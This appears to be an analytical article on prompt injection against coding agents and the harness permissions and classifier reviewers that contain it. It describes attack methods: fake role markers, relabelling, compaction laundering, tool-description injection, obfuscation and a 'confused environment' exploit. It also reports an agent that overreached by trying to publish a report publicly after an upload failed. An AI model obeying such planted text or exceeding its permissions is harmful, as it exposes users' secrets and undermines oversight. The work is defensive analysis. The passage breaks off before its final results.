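A model could reliably identify the role of a piece of text by finding the most recent real control token and reading the role after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a very small network of the same general type can do this. But in normal training data, real markers, apparent markers and style all agree, so a model that relies on the wrong cue makes no errors for training to correct. When the researchers trained a small model to resist misleading content, it shifted its attention to markers,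 including fake ones. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B against either kind of imitation gave little or no protection against the other.

They concede that future models may learn to resist these particular imitations if developers include examples in training. Changing the model's architecture can be more effective. Yang and colleagues tested a published model that represents instructions and data differently from the first layer on. Attacks using lookalike markers succeeded 0.3% of the time on this model, compared with 74.0% on its unmodified counterpart, but accuracy on normal tasks dropped from 86.1% to 74.7%.

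Detection is a less demanding defence, because the software that runs the model always has a record of each message's true role. A probe can estimate which role the model has assigned to each part of the text, and the software can raise an alarm where the estimated and true roles differ. In Edelman and colleagues' tests, this method separated attacks from clean conversations almost perfectly. It can't catch an injection that persuades the model without impersonating anyone.

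### Labels that the harness gets wrong

The probe's alarm depends on the harness having recorded the text's true role. In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe attacks in which the harness supplies a false role. In prompt injection as they define it, the attacker's text keeps its low rank but is written to make the model follow it anyway. In role confusion, the label is correct but the model misreads it. In the attacks they call instruction privilege escalation, the harness places low-ranking text in a user or system message while rebuilding the model's input, and the model reads the false label correctly. They reproduced harmful relabelling on all six coding harnesses they tested.

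All of these attacks are prompt injection in the broad sense, because text written by an attacker leads the model to act against its user's wishes. But they need different remedies. A model that read every label correctly and ranked the roles perfectly would resist the first two attacks, but it would still follow relabelled text because it relies on the label.

Labels can disappear when an agent runs out of room for its conversation and replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), a study from the security company Pixee, compared how nine coding harnesses prepare that summary. Five of them, including Pi and Cline, turn the conversation into one long text in which plain words mark who said what. They don't escape the same words when they appear in a file or on a web page, so the model that writes the summary can't distinguish a stranger's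 label from the harness's. In 87% to 100% of trials, the summary attributed planted text to the user.

Codex, Gemini CLI and two others keep each message's role in a separate field, and the rate for them was 0%. Their summaries often kept the planted text too, but as text the agent had read in a document. Dabirsiaghi mostly tested the harnesses' summarising components outside the finished products, on invented conversations, so the rates describe those components and don't predict how often users would be harmed. The difference between harnesses is still hard to explain except by how they store roles.

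The problem is better fixed in the harness's code than in the summarising prompt. Adding a warning to the prompt stopped only 13% to 25% of cases, because an accurate summariser should record what the user appears to have said. Checking the summary in code against the user's real messages, which the harness still holds, caught 77% of cases and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Escaping the labels before flattening would prevent the ambiguity.

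Labels that record where text came from can be lost in ordinary operation, without any forgery. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested a plugin for DeepSeek Harness that labels untrusted sources and restricts edits accordingly. The plugin kept the labels in its own memory. When the harness reapplied the plugin, the new copy had no label for the earlier source and treated the context as user input, so it allowed an edit it should have restricted. A change of data format between releases caused a similar failure. The repaired plugin rebuilds the labels from the harness's own history at every decision.

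### Bugs in software and weaknesses in models

Token leakage is best classed as an implementation flaw. Chat formats depend on the rule that only the template can open a message, and software that lets text in a README open one breaks that rule. Like the flaws behind forged calls, the leak is deterministic, and a test can confirm that it is fixed.

If a publisher leaves tool markers undeclared, or a serving program encodes strangers' text with the template's encoder, message content can do what the format forbids, and the injected call is still genuine. The tokenizer library may be working as documented, since its option is meant to cover only tokens that the publisher has declared special, but then the fault lies with the publisher or the serving program.

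Lost provenance is usually a flaw of the same kind. The harness had the source information and a field or record to keep it in, but dropped it. A summary that the model writes after reading both the developer's request and the README is a harder case, because it has no single source. Labelling it as the user's words is clearly wrong. Giving it the rank of the least trusted text that went into it would be safe, but an agent reads files constantly, so nearly everything in its memory would soon have the lowest rank. Harness developers can prevent the false label with ordinary code, but how much authority mixed text should carry is a design question.

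When a model treats text that imitates the real markers as genuine, the weakness is in the model. The tokenizer and harness both worked correctly, since the first encoded the imitation as plain text and the second labelled it as tool output. The model should have relied on the real markers, but training had given it only a tendency to do so. The results for the modified architecture suggest that this limitation of current models isn't permanent. Until it is fixed, passing a test against known imitations doesn't show that a model will resist new ones.

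For the upload in the log, the investigator can check these causes in order. She first compares the role of each message in the model's input with the harness's record of where the text came from. If a README paragraph has the user role, that points to the harness. If the roles are right, she looks for control tokens inside the tool message, which would point to the tokenizer. If she finds none, the model either mistook the paragraph for the developer's words or recognised it as part of a file and followed it anyway. Rerunning the task many times without the imitation markers, but with the request still in place, can help distinguish these two causes, though it can't show which one produced a particular call.

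## Prompt injection that leads to genuine calls

A model can correctly identify a paragraph as part of a README and still do what the paragraph asks, and often it should. A developer who asks an agent to set up a repository wants it to read and carry out the setup steps, and a model that ignored every instruction in every file would be useless for the job. Prompt injection exploits this tendency to follow instructions in files. The resulting call is genuine and usually correctly formed.

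### How a stranger's paragraph becomes a call

The attacker's text first has to reach the model, which happens when the agent reads even one source containing it during ordinary work. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists places where coding agents pick up such text: READMEs, code comments, issue reports, package manifests, web pages, and the rules files in which projects keep instructions for agents.

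Tool descriptions can carry injected instructions. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an MCP client puts the names and descriptions of the available tools into the system prompt. Whoever publishes a tool can therefore place text there before the agent has opened a file, even if the tool never runs. The tool's results, which arrive later as tool messages, can also carry instructions.

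The model then chooses its next action on the basis of everything in its input. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write this step as

a ~ f( · | p, Tr, M),

which means that the action a is a random draw from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the record Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the stored memory M. The README is somewhere in Tr. A paragraph there that asks for an upload can raise the probability of an upload call, just as a request in p would, and the model writes the call in the same way in both cases.

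The checks that follow examine the call. Schema validation confirms that a tool named `run_command` exists and that its argument is a string, so it accepts an upload command whether or not the developer wanted the upload. The permission check confirms that the agent may use the tool. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, and the check allows both.

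A check that receives only the call must return the same answer for two identical calls, even if they came from different contexts. A stricter schema or a tidier log of calls can't change that.

Shi and colleagues argue from the halting problem (no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop) that nobody can determine in advance whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. A harness can still stop an upload without predicting what the agent will do, because it can refuse the request when the agent makes it. The difficulty is refusing unwanted uploads while still allowing wanted ones.

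### What counts as an injection

One common definition is that a prompt injection occurs when a data input, such as an email, a web page or a tool response, contains a prompt. Siu and colleagues attribute this definition to earlier work by Liu and colleagues. It is practical because a detector can apply it to a text without knowing the user's task.

(Siu and colleagues may be unfair to Liu and colleagues. When they write the older definition as a formula, it also requires that the resulting action fail to serve the user's task. That version wouldn't condemn a recipe for the instruction to bake at 350°F, which is their own example of what the older definition gets wrong.)

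Their alternative makes security a relation between an action and its context. The user's task must be one that the agent may pursue, and the run so far must have kept to it. The action itself must serve the task. Information may flow only where the permissions of its source allow. Finally, the instructions behind the action must come from an authenticated source, meaning a logged-in user or a process of the system itself, unless the action serves the task anyway. An indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives through outside content, occurs when

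s ∉ S and H(a) = 0

for some source s of the instructions that the agent followed. S is the set of authenticated sources, and H(a) is 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it doesn't. In a direct injection, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to override the operator, for example by telling a shop's assistant to ignore its rules and explain how it sets prices.

The two definitions come apart on a README that the developer has asked the agent to follow.

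| What the README tells the agent to do | What the developer asked for | Any instruction in data | Contextual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the listed packages | Follow the setup steps | Injection | Not an injection |
| Install the listed packages | Summarise the README | Injection | Injection, if the agent obeys |
| Upload the secrets file to an outside server | Follow the setup steps | Injection | Injection, if the agent obeys |
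| Install the packages from a stranger's server | Follow the setup steps | Injection | Not an injection, but see below |
| Run a helper program that secretly steals files | Follow the setup steps | Injection | Depends on how one judges H |

The first definition classifies every row the same way, so a harness that enforced it would never let the agent follow a README. The contextual definition distinguishes the package installation from the upload, and it classifies the same installation differently when the developer only wanted a summary.

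However, the formula gets the third row right only on one reading of the request. The user said to follow the steps in the README, and the upload is one of them. The upload therefore serves her task if the task was to do whatever the README lists, but not if it was to get the software working. Nearly everyone would choose the second reading, but that is an interpretation of what she meant, and the formula assumes it.

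The fourth row exposes an inconsistency in Siu and colleagues' account. They describe a recipe website that tells a cooking assistant which payment method to use. They call this a violation because only the user may choose a payment method, but they accept that the purchase serves her task. Under their formula it isn't a violation, because the formula allows an unauthenticated source when the action serves the task. Judging each argument of a call separately would probably resolve this, since the developer in the fourth row asked for the packages but didn't authorize a stranger to choose the server.

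Willison (2026) raised a case much like the last row, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files with a helper before running the tests, and the helper steals data. H is 1 if judged by what the command appears to do, but 0 if judged by its effect. Siu and colleagues treat H as an oracle, an ideal function that specifies what a perfect check would have to know, and suggest that a language model acting as a judge could approximate it. Unless that model also inspects the helper, it can judge the command only by what it appears to do.

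The formula also doesn't require an attacker. Suppose an honest maintainer writes a README instructing agents to publish every change immediately, and an agent obeys although the developer only wanted a draft. That counts as an injection. "Injection" seems the wrong word for a careless instruction, but the developer needs the same protection whether the instruction is careless or malicious.

### How attackers word the request and where they put it

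Existing taxonomies sort attacks by the attacker's goal, the route of delivery and the stage of the attack, among other things. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 of these taxonomies and proposed PIAtlas, which sorts attacks only by how the attacker constructs the text. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class covers something an attacker can change without changing the request.

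An attacker can present the request to upload the secrets file in several ways. *Instruction manipulation* states it as a bare command or disguises it as an ordinary setup step. *Structural spoofing* makes the text appear to come from a trusted part of the conversation, for instance with fake role markers. *Obfuscation* encodes or translates the request so that a filter misses it but the model can still read it. *Social engineering* supplies a reason, such as that the maintainers need the file to fix a security hole. *Scenario framing* tells the model that it is in a special mode with different rules, and *output coercion* forbids it to refuse or to ask the developer first.

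Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them. The model's labels closely matched the first author's on a blind sample of 300. Of the 4,663 labeled instructions from benchmarks, 77% used one or two classes and none used more than five. AgentDojo covers four classes and InjecAgent only two, and neither includes scenario framing. A model can therefore score well on either benchmark without being tested on the full range of classes.

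People who attack a live defence use a different mix of techniques. In LLMail-Inject, a competition against a defended email assistant, 69% of the sampled attacks used obfuscation, compared with 5% in the benchmarks. Some of that difference may come from the classifiers that contestants had to get past, but deployed agents often have such classifiers too.

PIAtlas deliberately leaves out where the injected text was, which is often more useful to an investigator because it tells her which file to remove before rerunning the task. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark sorts attacks by the part of a tool that the attacker controls. It combines 65 user tasks, 304 harmless tools and 405 malicious ones into 2,000 test cases, and the tools really run. An attack succeeds if it achieves the attacker's goal in the agent's workspace, such as changing a sensitive file.

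| Attack type | What the attacker controls | Instruction to the model? | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Tool description | Yes | 20.2 |
| Retrieval injection | Data that a harmless tool retrieves | Yes | 20.0 |
| False error | Tool result that poses as an error message | Yes | 39.2 |
| User impersonation | Tool result that poses as the user | Yes | 45.7 |
| Out-of-scope parameter | An input field the tool doesn't need | No | 76.5 |
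| Name collision | A name close to a trusted tool's | No | Only in combination |
| Preference manipulation | A description that praises the tool | No | Only in combination |
| Tool transfer | Tool result that redirects the agent to another tool | Implied | Only in combination |

Seven combinations of these bring the number of tested types to twelve. Across all twelve attack types and ten models, the average success rate was 40.35%. Rates for individual models ranged from 19.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures are out of date.

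The most successful single attack contains no instruction. A malicious tool declares an extra input, such as the name of the language model in use, and the model fills it in. Under Siu and colleagues' scheme, this is chiefly a failure to control where information flows. A model could still fail the test even if it ignored every command in every document.

A model's vulnerability can also vary widely between attacks, which an average obscures. GPT-5 followed instructions in tool results that posed as the user 0.3% of the time, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions 48.9% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 91.8% and 2.6%. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 had learned to rank messages by role, which protects against malicious tool results but makes the model more likely to obey a third party's tool description in the system prompt. The benchmark can't confirm this because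 the attacks differed in wording as well as position.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because a model also needs skill with tools to carry out an attack. The pattern is loose in their data. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 completed similar shares of user tasks under attack (84% and 86%), but attacks succeeded far less often on GPT-5 (37%) than on DeepSeek-V3.1 (61%).

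### How often it works in 2026

By the summer of 2026, some measured attack success rates had fallen to zero. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code and Codex public on 17 July, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In this mode, a separate classifier model reviews each proposed action and blocks those that exceed the user's request or seem to result from hostile content. Auto mode is in effect an attempt to apply the contextual definition in a product.

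If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at a scenario tend to end the same way, the success rate for new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as 4%. Neither limit applies to an attacker who studies the system and adapts.

Other results from 2026 are consistent with this. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, citing the system card for Opus 5, called Opus 5 the company's least injectable model so far. In June, Willison described a public challenge to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on the older Opus 4.6. Nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts. The assistant's instructions explicitly told it not to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email. That rule is sensible for email, but it wouldn't help an agent whose job is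 to follow a README.

However, Edelman and colleagues' imitation user messages worked on Opus 5 about as often as the user's own requests, though not inside Claude Code. The zero therefore describes a product with several layers and is weak evidence about the model alone. According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, injections scattered through a library's source code led both Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code in their automatic modes. One of the affected models was Sonnet 5, against which Trajectory Labs had recorded no successes.

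Defences with low reported attack success rates have failed against determined attackers before. Maloyan and Namiot summarise a study by Nasr and colleagues of six systems for detecting injections. Attacks had reportedly succeeded less than 12% of the time against each system, but attacks optimised against the particular system succeeded 78% to 93% of the time. Those detectors were from an earlier generation, and current products may well be harder to beat, but showing this would require testing them with attacks adapted to each product.

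Even a very low attack success rate may not be low enough. Only about 2% of the distinct entries in LLMail-Inject and one other competition achieved their goal, but an attacker who can send a thousand emails needs only one to work.

### An exploit with no malicious instruction

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that he could get Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute his code after a user asked it to summarise a web page. The page offered an archive of encoded records. The agent refused to run the decoding program in the archive and wrote its own, which loaded a file that Rehberger had named after a standard Python component.

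According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the researcher ran each of three variants of the exploit five times and succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. This shows that the exploit works, but five runs are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, since four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 30% to over 99%.

Willison (2026) first discussed this as a failure of protection against prompt injection in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Three days later he added a correction, after a commenter called hyperpape pointed out on the forum Lobste.rs that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack".

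The objection holds under both definitions. The attacker controlled which of the agent's tools failed, which files were in the folder, and what those files were named. The exploit doesn't depend on any command hidden in the data, and each step the agent took was a reasonable way to summarise the page. The model wrote all of the calls itself, so none were forged.

Under a looser definition, this attack would still count as prompt injection, because material that an attacker prepared entered the model's input and led it to do something the user didn't want. The narrower definition is more useful, though, because the two problems have different remedies. Programmers have made the mistake behind this attack for decades, and a model that Anthropic had trained never to obey instructions in web pages would have made it too. It would still have written the decoder, and Python would still have loaded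 the planted file.

A README can contain an openly harmful instruction, such as telling the agent to upload the secrets file, or one that looks harmless, such as recommending a helper that is in fact malicious. Rehberger's archive needed neither, because the agent found the file on its own. The more harmless the instruction looks, the less a text filter can detect, and the more security depends on what the agent's programs can access when they run. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no accessible credentials.

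In one of Rehberger's variants, the planted file starts a second Claude Code session and supplies its instructions. The second session follows the attacker's instructions, so its calls result from prompt injection, although the first session's calls don't.

In a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command. The classifier had allowed the command that started the process.

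### Can anyone patch it?

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned, in an article by David C, that prompt injection might never be properly mitigated. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports his reason, which is that language models enforce no real separation between instructions and data. Damianakis and Psounis say the field broadly views injection as "not solvable, only containable", and name OpenAI among those who have said so publicly.

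On this view, injection is a design weakness, because more training lowers its success rate but no code fix eliminates it.

This may be true only of today's models. A future model based on the modified architecture that Yang and colleagues tested might separate the two completely.

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not settle the case of the README. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because nobody wants a shop's database to execute a search term, but the developer does want her agent to execute the setup steps. If the steps were marked as data, the model would still have to decide which of them to act on, which is the judgment that H stands for in the formula. Separation might fully protect an agent that only summarises documents, but it can be only part of the solution for an agent that is asked to follow instructions in documents.

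The same premise also supports demanding that companies selling agents limit what a model can do when it follows a stranger's text. NCSC advises designers to assume that an injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the system's tools could do. Limits outside the model therefore matter more than keeping malicious text out.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from stealing the data this way, and the last is usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

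In January 2026, an email led the assistant in the mail program Superhuman to send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's online form. This was possible because Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts such forms. The company treated the report as urgent and issued a fix. In July, Ayush Paul showed that a website could extract personal details from Claude's chat product through the sequence of links it got the model to open. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the model could visit but had made an exception for links on pages the model had already fetched. It then removed that exception.

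Neither repair made the model less likely to follow injected instructions. OpenAI says that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests and so leaves fewer ways to send data out.

It therefore makes sense to classify how the model was persuaded separately from the damage that followed. The model followed the email because of a design weakness shared by the whole industry. But the data could leave because of a fault in a particular product, which its owner could find, fix and test like any other. A vendor who points to the unsolved problem of injection hasn't explained why the product let the data out.

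The same distinction applies to Anthropic's answer to Rehberger. By his paraphrase, the company told him that auto mode works as designed and is "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That is accurate about classifiers, but it leaves open what should contain the damage when the classifier fails. Rehberger replies that the operating system's isolation and control of network traffic have to contain it.

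Limits of this kind work well against theft, but less well when the attack misuses an action the product is meant to perform. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy reported that hidden instructions in a source document could make Microsoft's Copilot alter the Word document it was helping to write and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could infect others. The attack doesn't need to send data off the machine, and Copilot must be able to edit the document to do its job. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication and, by Willison's account, has found no mitigation that covers the whole class of attack.

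## Broad permissions chosen by the user

Every agent works under permissions from its user, such as Copilot's permission to edit the Word document. These permissions determine what an attack can do once the model has followed instructions in a stranger's text or a faulty harness has accepted a forged call.

A permission affects how much harm a bad call can do, but it is not an attack, because it adds no text to the model's input and generates no calls. If the developer in the example lets her agent upload anything anywhere and nobody exploits this, the setting may never harm her. But the same README paragraph might lead to an approval prompt that she declines under a stricter setting and to the loss of her passwords under this one.

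An agent can also make a harmful call without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may overreach while trying to help, misjudge what the action will affect, follow an injected instruction, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see the last of these in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example of overreach from inside the company. After an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic reviewer blocked the attempt. Under full access, Claude would have published the report, and the log entry would have looked like a theft.

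### What a user can grant

A user can approve actions one at a time, list commands that may always run, mark a folder as trusted, have a second model approve actions, or remove the checks altogether. Claude Code and Codex both offer these options but arrange them differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex combines a sandbox, which limits the files and network an action can reach, with an approval policy that sets when Codex must stop and ask. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's sandbox as separate from its permission mode, which controls only whether the agent asks first.

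| Mode | What runs without asking the user | What the mode leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | The user may approve something harmful |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits | Also file edits and commands such as `rm` and `mv` in the working folder | The user sees the changes only afterwards |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | What Manual allows, plus anything a rule allows; it refuses the rest | A broad rule still lets harmful commands through |
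| Claude Code, auto | Whatever the reviewing model lets through | It "does not guarantee safety" |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Nearly everything | It gives "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" |
| Codex, Ask for approval | Edits and commands in the workspace, without network access | Nobody reviews actions inside the sandbox |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same, plus requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approves | The reviewer can make mistakes |
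| Codex, full access | Everything | There is no sandbox and no approval |

An allowlist can be much broader than it looks. The Claude Code rule `Bash(npm test)` allows one command, but `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that starts with `python`. A Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs, so the second rule allows practically anything. Deny rules block matching actions, and in Claude Code they apply in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`.

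Trusting a folder is also easy to misunderstand. Depending on the setup, Codex may open a folder as read-only until the user marks it as trusted, after which it can edit files and run commands there. Marking a folder as trusted determines where Codex may work, but it doesn't make the README in a stranger's repository any safer.

Automatic review covers different actions in the two products. Claude Code's classifier reviews shell commands and network requests unless a rule or a built-in exemption has already settled them. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review doesn't run for routine actions the sandbox already allows. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the proportions with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of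 the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, which left three for a person to decide.

In Manual mode, or with Codex's default settings, the developer would see a prompt before the secrets file was uploaded. In auto mode the classifier should block the upload, because Anthropic designed it never to approve sending secrets to outsiders. With full access the upload would run without a prompt. But if the developer had once allowed all Python commands, a Python script could upload the file without a prompt even in Manual mode. Auto mode suspends rules that broad, so switching to it would add a check for her.

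### How people approve

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. However, users can reject a plan because it is poor, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether they notice danger.

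Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading what they approve.

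The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own code. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest, which would explain part of the decline. Neither point seems likely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point gap. However, the study comes from the company that sells the reviewer.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. By June 2026, about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, often one as broad as the Python rule. Trębacz and colleagues report the same habits at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration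 file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent without a sandbox or approvals.

Automatic reviewers also make mistakes, as the vendors' own tests show.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | 17 |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7 |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after repairs | 12, then 7 |
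| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7 |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic injections: remote code, stolen secrets, uploads | 0.7 |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic injections of all kinds | 9.8 |

These rates can't be used to rank the two products, because each vendor wrote its own tests. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, but those actions came from real sessions, and Anthropic calls this figure "the honest number". Trębacz and colleagues say most of the injections their reviewer missed in the wider test were not very serious. Both reviewers rarely interrupted work. Anthropic's blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless calls, and OpenAI's approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of internal traffic.

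In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

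In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it wrote that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. Both can be true because the August study measured typical reviewers rather than careful ones. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

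It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference isn't necessarily due to the reviewer, because users choose their own mode and may do so according to the task.

None of these averages covers attacks that target the reviewer itself. In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute used such an attack successfully against both products' automatic modes.

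### When a permission is a real choice

A permission counts as a policy choice if the person who gave it had authority over what was at risk, knew roughly what it covered, and could have refused, and if the software kept to that scope. If the software went further, for instance because an approval dialog misdescribed the command, that is an implementation flaw, even if the user was willing. If the person didn't know the scope or couldn't refuse, either someone else made the choice or the design relied on consent that the person never gave.

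Full access usually meets the conditions. A Claude Code user has to enable bypassPermissions when starting a session, and the first time she does so interactively, a dialog asks her to accept responsibility for what runs without checks. In OpenAI's desktop app, full access appears in the menu only after the user turns it on in the settings, according to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page. OpenAI's *Permissions* reserves the mode for cases where such broad access is "intentional". A developer who accepts these terms and loses her secrets file to an injected command has still been attacked, but the lack of a permission prompt is not a fault in the product.

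Defaults are harder to classify. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In current versions it is the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use the health-data configuration. Users who had already set a different default keep it. Everyone else sees a notice once and can change modes with a keystroke, so they can refuse, but it is less clear that they know the scope of what they are accepting. The documentation's list of what the classifier blocks has more than forty entries, and users cannot learn from any list which calls the classifier will misjudge.

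If the classifier lets a harmful upload through in a session that started this way, it is hard to say that the developer accepted the risk. Anthropic accepted it for her, after tests in which manual approval did worse. That may well be the right decision for the product, but the passwords put at risk didn't belong to Anthropic. The case fits the category of design weakness better than that of a policy choice by the user.

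When an administrator sets permissions, the organisation has chosen them, even if individual developers have not. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and someone with authority over the company's code made that choice. Whether that authority extends to customers' data in the same repository depends on what the company has promised its customers. Administrators can also limit the permissions employees can grant. OpenAI lets its own staff use Codex only in read-only and workspace modes, not with full access, and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

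A downloaded repository has no authority over the developer's machine, so Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if it sets the mode to auto or bypassPermissions. Claude Code accepts the other modes from that file, which means a repository can start a terminal session in acceptEdits. An investigator who finds acceptEdits active therefore can't assume that the developer chose it. If an attacker changed the setting, it doesn't count as anyone's policy choice.

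When a user approves many prompts in a row, it is doubtful that she knows what she is approving. Suppose the developer approved the upload at the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon. She had the authority to approve it and could have refused, and the prompt showed the right command. She agreed by the ordinary standard for signatures, but if only about one tester in twenty refuses an obviously dangerous command at that stage, her click is poor evidence that she understood it. Blaming her also wouldn't prevent the next upload. A product that relies on the sixtieth answer has a design weakness even if every prompt is accurate, and an investigator should find out how many prompts came before the one for the upload.

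When a user chooses "Always allow", she sees one command, but the rule also covers related ones. A developer who allows Python so that she can run her tests would realize, if she thought about it, that Python can also send files, but she has probably agreed only to the tests. The rule also still applies when she opens a stranger's repository a month later. Much of the fault lies with the software if it offers a broad rule when asking about a single command, but the choice is hers if she wrote the rule by hand after reading what it covers.

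Some approvals also change the permission mode. When Claude Code presents a plan, the first option normally approves it and switches the session to auto mode. A developer may agree with the steps without noticing that she has changed who will check them. The option's wording states the switch, so the problem is milder than if the switch were hidden.

Auto mode applies a stricter test to what users write in conversation. Telling Claude "you can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user must name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action. Prohibitions such as "don't push" are less secure, because the classifier rereads them from the transcript at every check and they can disappear when the harness shortens the conversation. Anthropic's documentation recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

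### Permission derived from the task

Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill has already indicated most of what the agent needs permission to do. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses the request itself to set the limits. Before the agent starts, a separate language model reads only the user's request and a vetted description of the tools, then writes a list of capabilities. Each capability names a tool, the kind of effect the tool may have, the permitted source of every sensitive argument, and how many times the agent may use it.

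A sensitive argument must either match a value in the request (or in a trusted record) or come from a stated field in the output of a stated tool. Arguments that carry no authority are free. Ordinary code then checks each call and allows it only if

right stage of the task ∧ right tool and effect ∧ permitted arguments ∧ uses left > 0,

where ∧ means "and".

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and an injected message tells it to pay Mallory instead. Both payments use the same tool and amount, so a rule that allows the payment tool allows both. ToolFence refuses the payment to Mallory because the recipient doesn't match the request. Li and colleagues describe the permissions formally as a guarded coloured Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places only when a condition holds. Tool output can supply values for the net to check, but it can't create a permission.

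The initial list may omit a step that the task needs. The call for that step then goes to another isolated model, which can grant a new capability for that task with exact arguments. ToolFence stores the pattern of each grant without its values, so similar requests later don't need another review.

Li and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. MCPTox plants instructions in tool descriptions, ASB (Agent Security Bench) covers injected tool results and poisoned memory, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps. The results below are for the Qwen3-max model.

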